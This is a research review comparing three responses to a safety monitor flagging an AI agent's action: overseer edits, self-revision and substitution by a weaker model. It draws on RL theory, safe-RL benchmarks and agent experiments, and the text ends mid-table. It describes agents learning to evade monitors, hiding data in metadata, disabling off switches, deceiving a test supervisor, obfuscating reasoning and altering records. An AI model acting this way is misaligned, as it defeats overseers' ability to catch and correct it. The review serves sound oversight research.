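# After a safety flag: should the overseer rewrite an AI agent's action, the agent revise it, or a weaker model replace it?

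## Three ways to respond to a flagged action

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to run commands, edit files, send messages or click through web pages on a user's behalf. It works in a loop. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the common version, in which the agent writes a short plan, picks a tool and fills in its arguments. The tool runs and returns a result. The plan, the tool call and the result are then added to the history, which the agent uses to plan its next step. A safety check can run after the agent chooses an action and before the tool executes it.

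A monitor is a model, program or person that checks a proposed action before it runs. Researchers often call an automated monitor a guardrail. Here, "overseer" means the monitor together with whoever operates it. A flag is the monitor's judgement that the action may be unsafe, though definitions of "unsafe" vary. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), a set of tests for agents that operate desktop computers, defines an unsafe action as one that would cause a serious side effect the task did not need, such as exposing data or changing the wrong file.

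Monitors sometimes flag safe actions (false positives) and sometimes let unsafe ones through (misses). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both error rates for the monitor in the company's coding product. The monitor blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls, and it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

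A flagged action should not run as it stands, but the task is still unfinished. The overseer can change the action and run the changed version (an overseer edit). It can also block the action and have the agent propose another (self-revision). Or a weaker but more trusted model can supply a replacement (substitution).

Suppose a public health office asks an agent to write a report on a survey of clinic patients and publish it on the office's website. The agent finishes the report and proposes to publish it, but an appendix still lists the names and birth dates of twelve patients, and the monitor flags the action. Anthropic's incident log includes a similar case, in which an agent prepared to post a script to an outside code-sharing service for debugging, although the user might have considered the script's contents confidential.

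### Overseer edit

In a minimal edit, the overseer removes the appendix and publishes the rest, or leaves the file alone and changes the destination to an internal folder. In a full rewrite, the overseer publishes a new version of the report, perhaps with the patient table replaced with counts by age group. Both the agent and the overseer contribute to the action that runs, and the overseer contributes more as the edit gets larger.

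Whether the agent learns that its action was edited depends on how the software is set up. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation of a widely used toolkit for building agents, describes how a reviewer can edit the arguments of a paused action. By default, the agent then receives a note that a reviewer replaced its call, with the version that ran and an instruction not to repeat the original. The developer can switch the note off. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* describes a version in which the agent sees the result of the edited action but isn't told about the change. In the example, an agent unaware of the edit may go on to email the clinics that the full patient table is in the appendix. LangChain advises keeping edits small, because a big change can lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool again.

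The editor's ability limits the result, though a minimal edit requires less ability because it keeps most of the agent's work. A full rewrite requires an overseer that can do the task and knows roughly what the agent knows. Automated monitors often know less, sometimes by design. Anthropic's coding monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's prose or the tools' outputs, partly so that the agent can't argue it into approval. A monitor with that view could refuse to publish the report but couldn't rewrite an appendix that the agent had copied from a file the monitor never saw.

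### Self-revision

When the agent revises a flagged action, it writes the whole replacement, and nothing runs until the monitor approves it. For example, the agent might go back to the survey data, rebuild the table with code numbers for the patients, and propose publishing the new file.

The agent may get a critique, meaning the monitor's explanation of the flag, or a denial with no reason. LangChain's reject option can produce either because its message is optional. A critique can also suggest a remedy. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the user blocks a deletion and asks for an archive instead. After a denial with no reason, the agent has to guess what was wrong. It could conclude that the problem was the website or the file format, and propose the same twelve names as a web page.

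A blocked agent can also get false information. LangChain's toolkit has a fourth option, "respond", which skips the action and returns the human's message as if it were the tool's output. LangChain's documentation advises against using it to refuse an action, because the model treats the message as a successful result. The agent in the example would carry on as if the report were online.

When the agent revises its own action, its ability limits the quality of the result, but it is usually the most capable party involved. The monitor still has to recognise a good revision, and the agent gets a limited number of attempts. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan allow two retries from the same state and then end the task. Some systems allow no revision. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for agents that try to break out of a test environment, which blocks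 the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

Self-revision, as used here, includes blocking the flagged action. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two arrangements that are easily confused. In one, the agent receives a prediction of what its action will cause, but only as advice, and may keep the action anyway. In the other, a check decides whether the action may run, and a blocked action goes back to the agent for revision and a second check.

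### Substitution

A trusted model is one that its operators judge unlikely to work against them, often because it is less capable. In the example, it receives the request and the history and writes its own publishing action. If it can't work out how to rebuild the patient table, it might publish a two-page summary with the headline figures. With a fixed fallback, which needs no model, the system saves the report as a private draft and notifies the office, whatever the flag was about. The author of the action is then either the trusted model or the programmer who chose the fallback months earlier.

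When a weaker model replaces the action, the agent need not learn anything about the flag. But if the agent resumes afterwards, it has to build on a step in its history that it did not propose. The weaker model's ability also limits the result for as long as that model stays in charge, which may be one action or the rest of the task. For example, when a user's request to one of Anthropic's Claude Fable models trips certain safety checks, a less capable Opus model answers and by default stays on for the rest of the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

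### Honest mistake or unsafe intent

The best design depends heavily on why the agent proposed the action. Anthropic's account of its coding monitor lists four reasons: the agent may overstep while trying to help, misjudge what its action will affect, follow instructions an attacker planted in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own. Two cases matter most when choosing a response: honest mistakes and unsafe intent. An agent that makes an honest mistake would have acted differently if it had the monitor's information. An agent with unsafe intent is working towards the unsafe result, whether the goal came from its training or from an attacker's text.

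Suppose the agent mistook the appendix for an anonymised version. A critique would correct that mistake, and because the agent built the report, it may also recall that three of the names appear as labels on a chart, which the monitor overlooked. An overseer who only deletes the appendix would publish those names in the chart. Using a weaker model's action instead is likely to be safe too, but the office would get a less detailed report.

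Suppose instead that the agent is trying to leak the names. From the same critique, it learns that the monitor reads appendices, and it may hide the names in the file's metadata in its next version. A minimal edit is not much better, because it removes only what the monitor found and publishes everything else the agent made. With a full rewrite or a substitute, the agent no longer writes this action. But if a trusted model publishes the agent's existing file, it also publishes whatever is hidden in it.

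Planted text is hard to handle because the user's task is still legitimate even though the agent is following someone else's instructions. Sun and colleagues designed their monitor for this case. It can let a plan proceed, refuse a request that is harmful throughout, or return a plan for revision when a harmless task has picked up a harmful part. Refusing the whole plan would stop the attack but also leave the office without its report.

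It is hard to say how often agents have unsafe intent. In its account of the coding monitor, Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. In July 2026, it published case studies of models acting on their own motives against a user's instructions, including one agent that altered records and another that hid a code change. Other behaviour falls between the two cases. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on security incidents in which Claude models took harmful actions without trying to hide them, while keeping to the exercises they had been given. When researchers altered one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm had become more likely. A critique pointing out the danger would have told the model little that it had not already written.

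The overseer rarely knows which case it faces, and many flags will be false positives. Suppose, hypothetically, that one action in 10,000 is truly unsafe. At the error rates Anthropic measured, 10,000 actions would produce roughly 40 false flags and, on average, fewer than one correct flag. The twelve names, for example, might belong to survey staff whom the office wants to credit. If the overseer rewrote the action, it would delete the credits without anyone noticing, whereas an agent given a critique could move the names to an acknowledgements page or ask the office.

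### What rare flags cost a long task

Capability loss is the drop in completed or useful work that an intervention causes. To see how it grows with the length of a task, let f be the share of actions that the monitor flags and n the number of actions in the task. If flags fall independently, the chance that a task meets at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

A monitor that flags a fraction f = 0.1% of actions would interrupt about 63% of tasks with n = 1,000 actions.

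Tasks of that length are realistic. *EdgeBench* (2026) has 134 tasks that each keep an agent working for at least 12 hours, and *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (Choi, 2026) describes an OpenAI coding agent that ran for about 25 hours without interruption. Counts of individual actions are harder to find, but AgentWiki, a community site and so a weaker source, reports that Kimi K2.6 made more than 4,000 tool calls in runs of 12 hours or more. At f = 0.1%, a task of 4,000 actions has a 98% chance of at least one flag.

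Some published rates can't be read directly as f because they count sessions rather than checked steps. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that the safeguards that hand Claude Fable 5's work to a weaker model triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. If each session had 100 checked steps (an invented figure) and each affected session had one flagged step, 5% of sessions would correspond to f of about 0.05%, which is below 0.1%.

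Assuming that flags are independent probably overstates the problem. An agent that spends an hour in a folder of patient records may trigger ten flags there and none elsewhere. If flags always came in groups of ten but still averaged one per 1,000 actions, only about 10% of tasks would have any flags.

A task can still succeed after a flag. Suppose each of its n actions is flagged with probability f, a flagged action succeeds with probability s, and every unflagged action succeeds. The whole task then succeeds with probability (1 − f(1 − s))^n. The table applies this formula to a task of 1,000 actions. The values of s and their ranking are invented.

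| Response to a flag | Invented s | Task success at f = 0.1% | Task success at f = 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-revision | 95% | 95% | 82% |
| Overseer edit | 90% | 90% | 67% |
| Substitution for one step | 70% | 74% | 30% |
| Task ends | 0% | 37% | 2% |

Once flags are common enough, a five-point gap between self-revision and overseer edit at a single step grows to fifteen points over the whole task. The choice hardly matters for a task of ten actions, because at a flag rate of f = 0.1% per action, even ending the task at every flag stops only about 1% of tasks. Anthropic says it lets its coding agent continue after a block for much the same reason, so that a false positive leads to one retry instead of the loss of a long session.

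If the weaker model keeps the task after the first flag, it would supply, on average, about 370 of the 1,000 actions at f = 0.1%. The loss would then depend on how well it does both ordinary work and the flagged step.

Retries raise s. If each revised proposal has an 80% chance of being acceptable (again an invented figure), two retries bring the chance of recovery to 96%. Recovery can still fail. In Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's 45 test tasks, the monitor halted the run on one task that had succeeded without it.

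Each retry gives an agent with unsafe intent another chance to get past the monitor. If the monitor misses 17% of unsafe actions, and the first flag leads to a full rewrite or a substitute action from a weaker model, the agent gets its unsafe action through 17% of the time. If the agent may make three proposals and the misses are independent, that rises to 43%. The 17% comes from agents that overstepped while trying to help, so the rate for deliberate attempts could be quite different. The misses would also not be independent in practice. The figure would be lower if the monitor recognised the same trick each time, and higher if a critique showed the agent what to avoid.

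## Theory and simulation of agents whose actions are changed

The calculations so far assume that the agent proposes the same actions however often the monitor steps in. But developers can train an agent while an overseer is changing its actions. The agent might then learn to propose safer actions, learn to get its actions past the overseer, or carry on as if no overseer existed. Reinforcement learning researchers have worked out when to expect each of these outcomes, mostly in toy worlds with a handful of states.

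In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in a state s and the agent takes an action a. The agent gets a reward R(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that the agent picks action a in state s. The aim of training is to find a policy with a high return, which is the sum of all rewards, with later rewards given less weight by a discount factor γ. Developers also train language models this way, for example by rewarding a model for writing code that passes its tests.

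### Proposed and executed actions

This model leaves no room for an overseer, because whatever the policy picks is what runs. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, dropped that assumption. Their modified-action Markov decision process has one extra term:

P_A(a | π, s)

P_A(a | π, s) is the probability that action a runs in state s when the agent has policy π. The model therefore distinguishes the virtual policy π, which describes what the agent proposes, from the empirical policy, which describes what runs after the overseer has acted. Without an overseer, P_A(a | π, s) equals π(a | s), so the two policies are the same.

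Overseer edits and substitutions both fit this term directly. With a fixed fallback, for instance, P_A moves all the probability of flagged actions onto the fallback. Self-revision fits in its simplest form, where the monitor blocks an action without a reason and the agent draws again from the same policy until something passes. The result is a formula that Langlois and Everitt use for constraints in general:

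P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s) / Z if the monitor allows a, and 0 otherwise

Here Z is the total probability that the policy gives to allowed actions. A critique doesn't fit this model as well because it gives the agent new information. It is easier to treat the critique as part of a new state in which the agent chooses again.

P_A can depend on the agent's whole policy, as well as on the action it has just proposed. The model therefore also covers an overseer who, before letting anything run, tests the agent in a simulation or inspects its neural network.

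### A worked example

Go back to the agent that wants to publish a clinic report, and suppose its training rewards complete reports. Action A publishes the report with the full patient table and pays 10. Nine times in ten the overseer catches A and replaces it with B, a private draft that pays 2. Action C pays 6, and the overseer never replaces it. An agent that always proposes A earns on average

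0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8

so it would earn more than twice as much by proposing C.

Whether a learner discovers that C is the better proposal depends on which action it credits with each reward. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a running estimate of each action's value. In the version that Langlois and Everitt analyse, the learner credits each reward to the action that ran. When the overseer swaps A for B, the learner therefore records a reward of 2 for B. It records a reward for A only the one time in ten that A runs, and that reward is 10. Its estimates settle at 10 for A, 2 for B and 6 for C, so it keeps proposing A and averages 2.8. A learner that compares the total reward of different policies gets 2.8 for A and 6 for C, and switches to C.

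C could be a report that replaces the patient table with counts for each age group, which is what the office would want, or one that hides the full table in the file's metadata, which the monitor doesn't check. Both versions get a reward of 6 and pass the monitor, so training favours them equally. The reward maximiser has learned to avoid the overseer's intervention, which may make it safe or only harder to catch.

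The strength of this push depends on what the overseer puts in place of A. If the overseer catches A with probability p and the replacement pays b, then always proposing A earns

(1 − p) × 10 + p × b

With b = 2, C is the better choice once p is above one half. If the replacement is worth 6 or more to the agent, C is never better for any p below 1, because the agent loses nothing compared with C when the overseer catches it. So a good edit that keeps most of the value of the agent's work reduces the pressure to evade the overseer, while a bare block or an aborted task increases it. This favors edits, but it also leaves the agent no reason to propose anything safe, since it loses little or nothing when the overseer fixes its proposals. It would keep proposing A after the overseer was gone. Langlois and Everitt give the example of a self-driving car that should not learn to rely on its supervisor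 to keep it on the road, because the supervisor will be there only during training.

### Which training objectives ignore the overseer

Langlois and Everitt study four training objectives. Without an overseer, all four lead to an optimal policy. With one, they come apart.

Reward maximisation picks the policy with the highest expected return and makes no assumptions about what happens between the proposed action and the reward. Evolution strategies, for example, try out many slightly different policies and shift towards the ones that score well. The resulting policy is the best one with the overseer present, which is why this learner switches to C.

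Bellman optimality, the objective behind Q-learning, defines the value Q of an action through the value of the actions that can follow it:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

The equation defines an action's value, Q, as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. The agent picks the action with the highest Q. Because P_A does not appear in the equation, a policy that solves it is optimal for a world without an overseer, even though all of the training took place under one. The proof holds for every kind of edit or substitution that P_A can describe.

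A related family of methods includes an algorithm called Sarsa. It values an action by what the agent's own policy would do next, instead of by the best possible next action:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

When an overseer can change the agent's actions, the next action a′ could mean either the action the agent will propose or the action that will run. If a′ is the proposed action, the objective is the virtual policy value, and the learner ignores the overseer, as Q-learning does. If a′ is the action that runs, the objective is the empirical policy value, and the learner accounts for the overseer's future changes but not for a change to the action it is choosing now.

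| Objective | Algorithm | Allows for changes to the current action | Allows for changes to later actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | No | Yes |

The empirical version can also fail to settle on a policy. Langlois and Everitt construct a case in which the overseer replaces an action only if the agent would propose it with probability 1. The action has the highest value while that probability is below 1, but becomes a bad choice once the probability reaches 1 and the overseer replaces it, so no policy is stable.

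Jan Leike and colleagues, who had designed several of the test environments, suspected that whether an agent ignores the overseer depends on whether its learning method is on-policy (learning from the agent's current behaviour) or off-policy (able to learn from other behaviour as well). Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it is on-policy but ignores the overseer as completely as Q-learning, which is off-policy.

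### Two incentives to avoid the overseer

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways a trained agent can avoid having its actions changed. With an adversarial policy incentive, training favours policies that avoid the change at the current step. The agent might choose an action that doesn't trigger the monitor, or its internal workings might come to look harmless to an overseer who inspects them. With an adversarial state incentive, training favours policies that move the world into a state where the overseer interferes less. The agent might work where nobody is looking, or disable its off switch.

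Formally, the overseer's rule can affect the reward by two routes. One goes through the policy, because training under a different rule produces a different policy, and the other bypasses it, because the rule changes which actions run. There is a policy incentive if the routes meet before the policy has influenced any state, and a state incentive if they meet only at or after a state that the policy has influenced. Reward maximisation allows both incentives, the empirical policy value allows only the state incentive, and the remaining two objectives allow neither.

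Adding one step to the worked example makes a Q-learner, empirical Sarsa and a reward maximiser behave differently. Before writing its report, the agent chooses a folder to work in. The overseer checks the shared folder, where the options are still A, B and C. Nobody checks the personal folder, where the agent has only one option, worth 5. Without discounting, a Q-learner values the shared folder at 10, so it enters that folder, proposes A and averages 2.8. Empirical Sarsa would also propose A in the shared folder, but it correctly values that folder at 2.8, so it works in the personal folder for 5. A reward maximiser enters the shared folder and proposes C for 6. If the personal folder also offered A at its full value of 10, the reward maximiser would work there instead.

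"Incentive" here describes which policies a training method selects. It doesn't require the agent to know that an overseer exists or to want anything unsafe. An agent that started out making honest mistakes could learn to evade the monitor because the evasive versions of its behaviour scored better. Langlois and Everitt cite a case in which William Saunders and colleagues trained agents with a learned filter that blocked dangerous actions, and an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter.

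Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had already studied interruptions in 2016. In their setting, an overseer temporarily replaces the agent's policy with a fixed one, which is close to substitution. They proved that Q-learning is unaffected by such interruptions in the long run, that ordinary Sarsa is affected, and that a small change to Sarsa fixes this. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates their definition of a "safely interruptible" agent as one whose learned policy, after arbitrarily many steps, has the same expected value whether or not anyone interrupts the agent during training. Langlois and Everitt extended the Q-learning result from interruptions to any change an overseer might make.

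Q-learning is guaranteed to converge only if every action runs infinitely often in every state, so the guarantee does not cover an overseer good enough to catch an action every time. In the worked example, A gets through one time in ten, which is enough. If the overseer always caught A, the learner would never record a reward for A, and its estimate of A's value would stay where it started.

### Simulated supervisors, off switches and whisky

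Langlois and Everitt checked the theory in three small environments. One represents an overseer who tests the agent before trusting it. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in reality or in a simulation, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. It can then complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. The reward for completing the task is 2 in reality and 0 in simulation, while the reward for exploiting the flaw is 3 in reality and 1 in simulation. If the agent is in reality, the overseer first runs its policy in the simulation. If the agent exploits the flaw there, the overseer aborts the real task and the agent gets a reward of −3.

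Each algorithm settled on the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards below follow from the payoffs, including the 10% of episodes that go to the other place.

| Learner | Usual choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits, and the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
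| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Behaviour the supervisor wants | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

Evolution strategies learned to deceive the supervisor by behaving well in the test and exploiting the flaw where doing so earned reward, although nobody gave the learner a goal of deceiving anyone. The method needed far more training data than the others, but it eventually found this policy, which had the highest reward. Empirical Sarsa avoided the supervisor by staying in the simulation, where nothing checked its actions.

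Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa began by completing the real task and earning close to 2, because of the order in which the software broke ties. With further learning they stopped doing so, and ended with a policy that the supervisor aborted almost every time. Langlois and Everitt argue that these agents are nonetheless preferable because they make the flaw in the reward obvious. A supervisor who keeps having to abort the same exploit knows that something needs fixing. This is a good argument during training, when a developer can still correct the reward. It is less reassuring for a deployed agent, which would be useless for the task and would depend on the supervisor for its safety every time.

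The other two environments are small grids in which the agent walks to a goal. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on the way unless the agent first makes a detour to disable its off switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, although individual runs of Virtual Sarsa wavered between strategies. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. In the other grid, a bottle of whisky lies on the path. Drinking it earns a small reward, but from then on the environment replaces 90% of the agent's actions with random ones. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies walked around the bottle, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky.

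Both results arise because the learner ignores changes to its actions, whether they come from a supervisor or from its own damaged controls. A developer can get the right behaviour in both grids, but only by deciding case by case which action to record. If the developer records the action the agent proposed instead of the one that ran, the same Q-learning algorithm treats the intervention as part of the environment and learns to account for it. In the worked example, the learner would then credit A with the reward that followed every proposal of A, and nine in ten of those rewards are worth only 2. Its estimate for A would fall to 2.8, and it would switch to C.

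### Replacement, projection and masking

Robotics researchers came to the same question through a practical problem. A drone that learns by trial and error can crash while it learns, so engineers put a safety check between the learner and the motors. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reviewed methods that guarantee safety both during and after training, and sorted them by how they change an action.

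All of the methods rely on a safety function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the software has verified that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. As a monitor, the function can reject safe actions (false positives) but never passes unsafe ones (misses).

Action replacement leaves a verified action alone and swaps any other for an action ψ(s):

executed action = a if φ(s, a) = 1, and ψ(s) otherwise

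The replacement action, ψ(s), depends on the state but not on what the agent proposed, so this method is the most similar to substitution. ψ(s) can be chosen at random from the verified actions, or it can come from a human or a failsafe controller, much as some aircraft hand over control to a simpler backup.

Action projection runs the verified action that is closest to the proposal:

executed action = the â that minimises dist(a, â), subject to φ(s, â) = 1

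Here dist is some measure of distance between two actions. Projection is the smallest edit that makes the action safe, so it is the mathematical ideal of a minimal overseer edit.

With action masking, the agent chooses among verified actions only. When there is a finite list of actions, its policy becomes

π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / (sum of π over the verified actions)

Masking uses the constraint formula from earlier, with φ defining which actions are allowed. Of the three methods, it is the closest to self-revision because the agent makes the final choice. But masking happens before the agent proposes an action, so there is no flag for the agent to respond to.

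Suppose a robot can steer anywhere between −40° and 40°, only angles between −20° and 20° are safe, and the agent proposes 30°. Projection changes this to 20°, the nearest safe angle. Replacement substitutes a random safe angle, or straight ahead if that is the failsafe. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues devised a form of masking that shrinks the range of actions to fit the safe range. Here it halves every angle, so 30° becomes 15°, and 10°, which was already safe, becomes 5°.

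Some published methods combine these ideas. Krasowski and colleagues describe one by Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues, in which the agent submits a ranked list of actions and the safety check runs the highest-ranked one that passes. If every action on the list fails, the check chooses a random safe action. The agent therefore chooses most replacements itself, but it gets no critique or second try. In another method, by Yifei Shao and colleagues, the check samples actions near the one the agent proposed and runs the closest safe one it finds, or a failsafe if it finds none.

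### The pendulum and quadrotor benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues tested all three approaches on two standard control problems: balancing a pendulum upright and keeping a simulated quadrotor hovering in place despite random disturbances. The quadrotor moves in a single vertical plane, so six numbers describe its state and two describe each action. They trained five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each, and trained the same algorithms without a safety check for comparison. In the main comparison, replacement actions were chosen at random from the safe ones.

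Replacement, projection and masking never violated the safety limits, as the mathematics guarantees. The unprotected learners kept violating them even after training converged. On the quadrotor, the harder and more informative task, replacement earned a higher average reward than projection or masking and intervened significantly less often. For replacement and projection, the intervention rate is the share of steps at which the check changed the action. For masking, it compares the size of the safe range over an episode with its size when the quadrotor hovers normally, so the masking figure isn't strictly comparable.

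Krasowski and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why a random safe action beats the smallest possible correction. Projection, which makes the smallest correction, puts the action right on the edge of the safe set. After a few corrections in a row, the quadrotor has hardly any safe actions left. Small numerical errors at the edge can also leave the optimisation without a solution. A random replacement lands anywhere in the safe set, often well inside it, and it makes the agent explore. Minimal edits to a language-model agent's work could cause a similar problem. If the overseer removes only the forbidden part of a bad plan, the agent continues from a point where its next step is likely to need correcting too.

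However, this result gives only limited support for having a weaker model replace an agent's action. Random safe actions are useful in training because a learner needs variety, but they would not help an office that wants its report published. The benchmark also does not show how much the choice of replacement matters on harder tasks, which Krasowski and colleagues list as a question for future research.

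They also varied what the learner stores after an intervention, which is the bookkeeping question again. They compared four options.

| Name | What the learner stores | Effect on the quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | The proposed action, with the reward from the executed one | Much worse with projection than with replacement |
| Adaption penalty | As naive, minus a penalty whenever the check steps in | Highest reward and fewest interventions with both methods |
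| Safe action | The executed action and its reward | Helped projection, hurt replacement |
| Both | The penalised proposal and the executed action | Helped projection, hurt replacement |

Storing the executed action probably made replacement perform worse because a random replacement is so unlike what the agent would have done. The effect was strongest with PPO, a widely used algorithm that assumes its training data come from its own current policy. A projected action is closer to the action the agent proposed, so it does less damage. If this holds for language models, a developer who wants to train an agent on corrected actions would do better with small edits to the agent's own work than with another model's replacements.

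A constant penalty for triggering the check was enough to give the best results. With it, the protected learners even beat the average of the unprotected ones. The worked example shows why a penalty might be necessary: a replacement with a high reward removes the agent's incentive to propose something safe, and the penalty restores it. Suppose the overseer's replacement B gives a reward of 8 instead of 2. Proposing A then averages 8.2, which beats C, so the agent relies on the overseer for safety. A penalty of 3 for each intervention lowers that average to 5.5, which makes C the better choice.

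*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) says developers can treat the safeguard as part of either the environment or the policy. If it is part of the environment, they train an unsafe policy that does well as long as the safeguard is in place. Removing the safeguard then lets through any unsafe actions the agent has learned to propose. If the safeguard is part of the policy, the policy they train never produces an unsafe action.

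### What carries over to language models

The guarantees of provably safe reinforcement learning don't carry over to agents that run shell commands or send email. Krasowski and colleagues say their methods need a verifiable definition of safety, a model of the system that covers everything relevant to safety, and accurate observations. Engineers can write down the physics of a quadrotor, but nobody has a function that can prove an arbitrary shell command or email safe. The monitors in use, unlike φ, miss some unsafe actions.

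The mathematics also assumes that a safe action always exists. A quadrotor that starts in a verified state can always stay in one, but an agent halfway through moving a database may have no safe option, since both continuing and stopping could lose data. Projection also requires a measure of distance between actions, and Krasowski and colleagues warn that one may not exist when actions aren't points on a scale. Changing one character in a file path can turn a harmless deletion into a disastrous one, while completely rewriting a report may change nothing that matters for safety. "The smallest safe edit" is a useful idea for text, but no one can compute it the way a controller computes the nearest safe steering angle.

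The difference matters most for the penalty. A quadrotor can avoid the penalty only by proposing verified actions, which are safe. An agent with a fallible monitor can also avoid it by proposing unsafe actions that the monitor misses. The penalty makes both versions of C more attractive. Krasowski and colleagues caution that it could fail altogether in other environments because of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what the designer intended.

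The incentive analysis transfers better, since it needs no verified set of safe actions. But it is unclear which row of the objectives table describes a language model. The convergence proofs assume a finite table of states and actions that the learner visits repeatedly, while a language-model agent almost never sees the same history twice. Developers mostly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of outputs that received more reward than usual. Langlois and Everitt tested the simplest of these, REINFORCE, in one extra experiment. The agent chose among three options with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the environment favoured whichever options the agent made least likely. Evolution strategies learned to put most of their probability on the worst option, and so averaged 0.55. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa kept choosing the best option and averaged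 −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the best and middle options and averaged −0.54, the lowest score of all. Its behaviour fits none of the four objectives, and Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of it to later work.

The way a developer assigns reward still gives some guidance on what each option would teach the agent. If the developer credits the agent's original proposal with the reward that follows, the overseer becomes part of the environment, and training favours proposals that earn high reward after the overseer intervenes. Under overseer edits, the agent would then earn reward for work that somebody else corrected. Under substitution by a weaker model, it would usually earn less, and so would have more incentive to avoid being flagged. Under self-revision, a developer might give one reward for the whole episode. An agent that proposes publishing the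 patient table, reads the critique and then publishes a clean version would score as well as one that published the clean version straight away. The agent would therefore have no incentive to evade the monitor, but also none to get the action right the first time.

These are predictions from theory. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to train language models under edits, blocks and substitutions and compare what they learn. The nearest work concerns flawed rewards in general. Çağatan and Zhao's *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in a set of classic grid environments rewritten as text. The models earned high visible rewards but did poorly on a hidden measure of safety, and further reinforcement learning widened the gap. They were already competent enough to find a rewarding strategy at once, and they locked into it before they discovered a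 safer one. That suggests a language model could find the disguised version of C sooner than a learner that starts from nothing, as evolution strategies did. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common in a model. Researchers could use it to find out whether a given kind of intervention makes models more cautious or more evasive.

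Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes the closest thing so far to a demonstration, although it came about by accident. A penalty for taking shortcuts had mistakenly affected a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a monitor that reads this text can be far better at catching reward hacking than one that sees only actions and outputs. Google's report estimates the penalty's effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while the features of solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of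 shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, since 1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 is about 4.1. The penalty applied to what the model wrote, not to its actions, so the run doesn't test any of the three designs. It does show the adversarial policy incentive in a language model, because training changed how the behaviour looked to a reader without making it rarer. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout, which supports that reading. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

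## Experiments comparing rewriting, self-revision and blocking

The theory so far concerns what an agent learns while an overseer changes its actions. Once training has finished, researchers can run a simpler experiment in which they handle each flagged output in several ways and compare how safe and useful the results are. One team has done this for written answers. For actions, researchers have mostly compared whole systems, each with its own monitor and response, so it is harder to tell how much the response contributed.

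### Three treatments for 426 failing answers

*RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) tested four models on 1,200 prompts covering healthcare, finance, law, education, customer support and programming. The models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An automated evaluator scored each answer from 0 to 10 on fairness, safety, reliability, transparency, privacy, accountability, inclusivity and user impact. Of the 4,276 usable answers, 426 scored below 7.0 overall and counted as failures.

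"Failure" here covers more than safety. Only 0.9% of answers fell short on safety itself and 3.7% on privacy, while 93.0% fell short on transparency, which includes citing sources and admitting limitations.

Each failing answer went through three treatments, with up to three rounds of each. In the first, the original model tried again from scratch without being told what was wrong. In the second, the original model used the evaluator's feedback to repair its answer. In the third, a different model, tuned for safety, used the feedback to rewrite the answer. In order, these resemble a bare denial, a critique followed by self-revision, and a full rewrite by the overseer.

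| Treatment | Passed on all eight dimensions | Passed on the five fixable dimensions | Usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry without feedback | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
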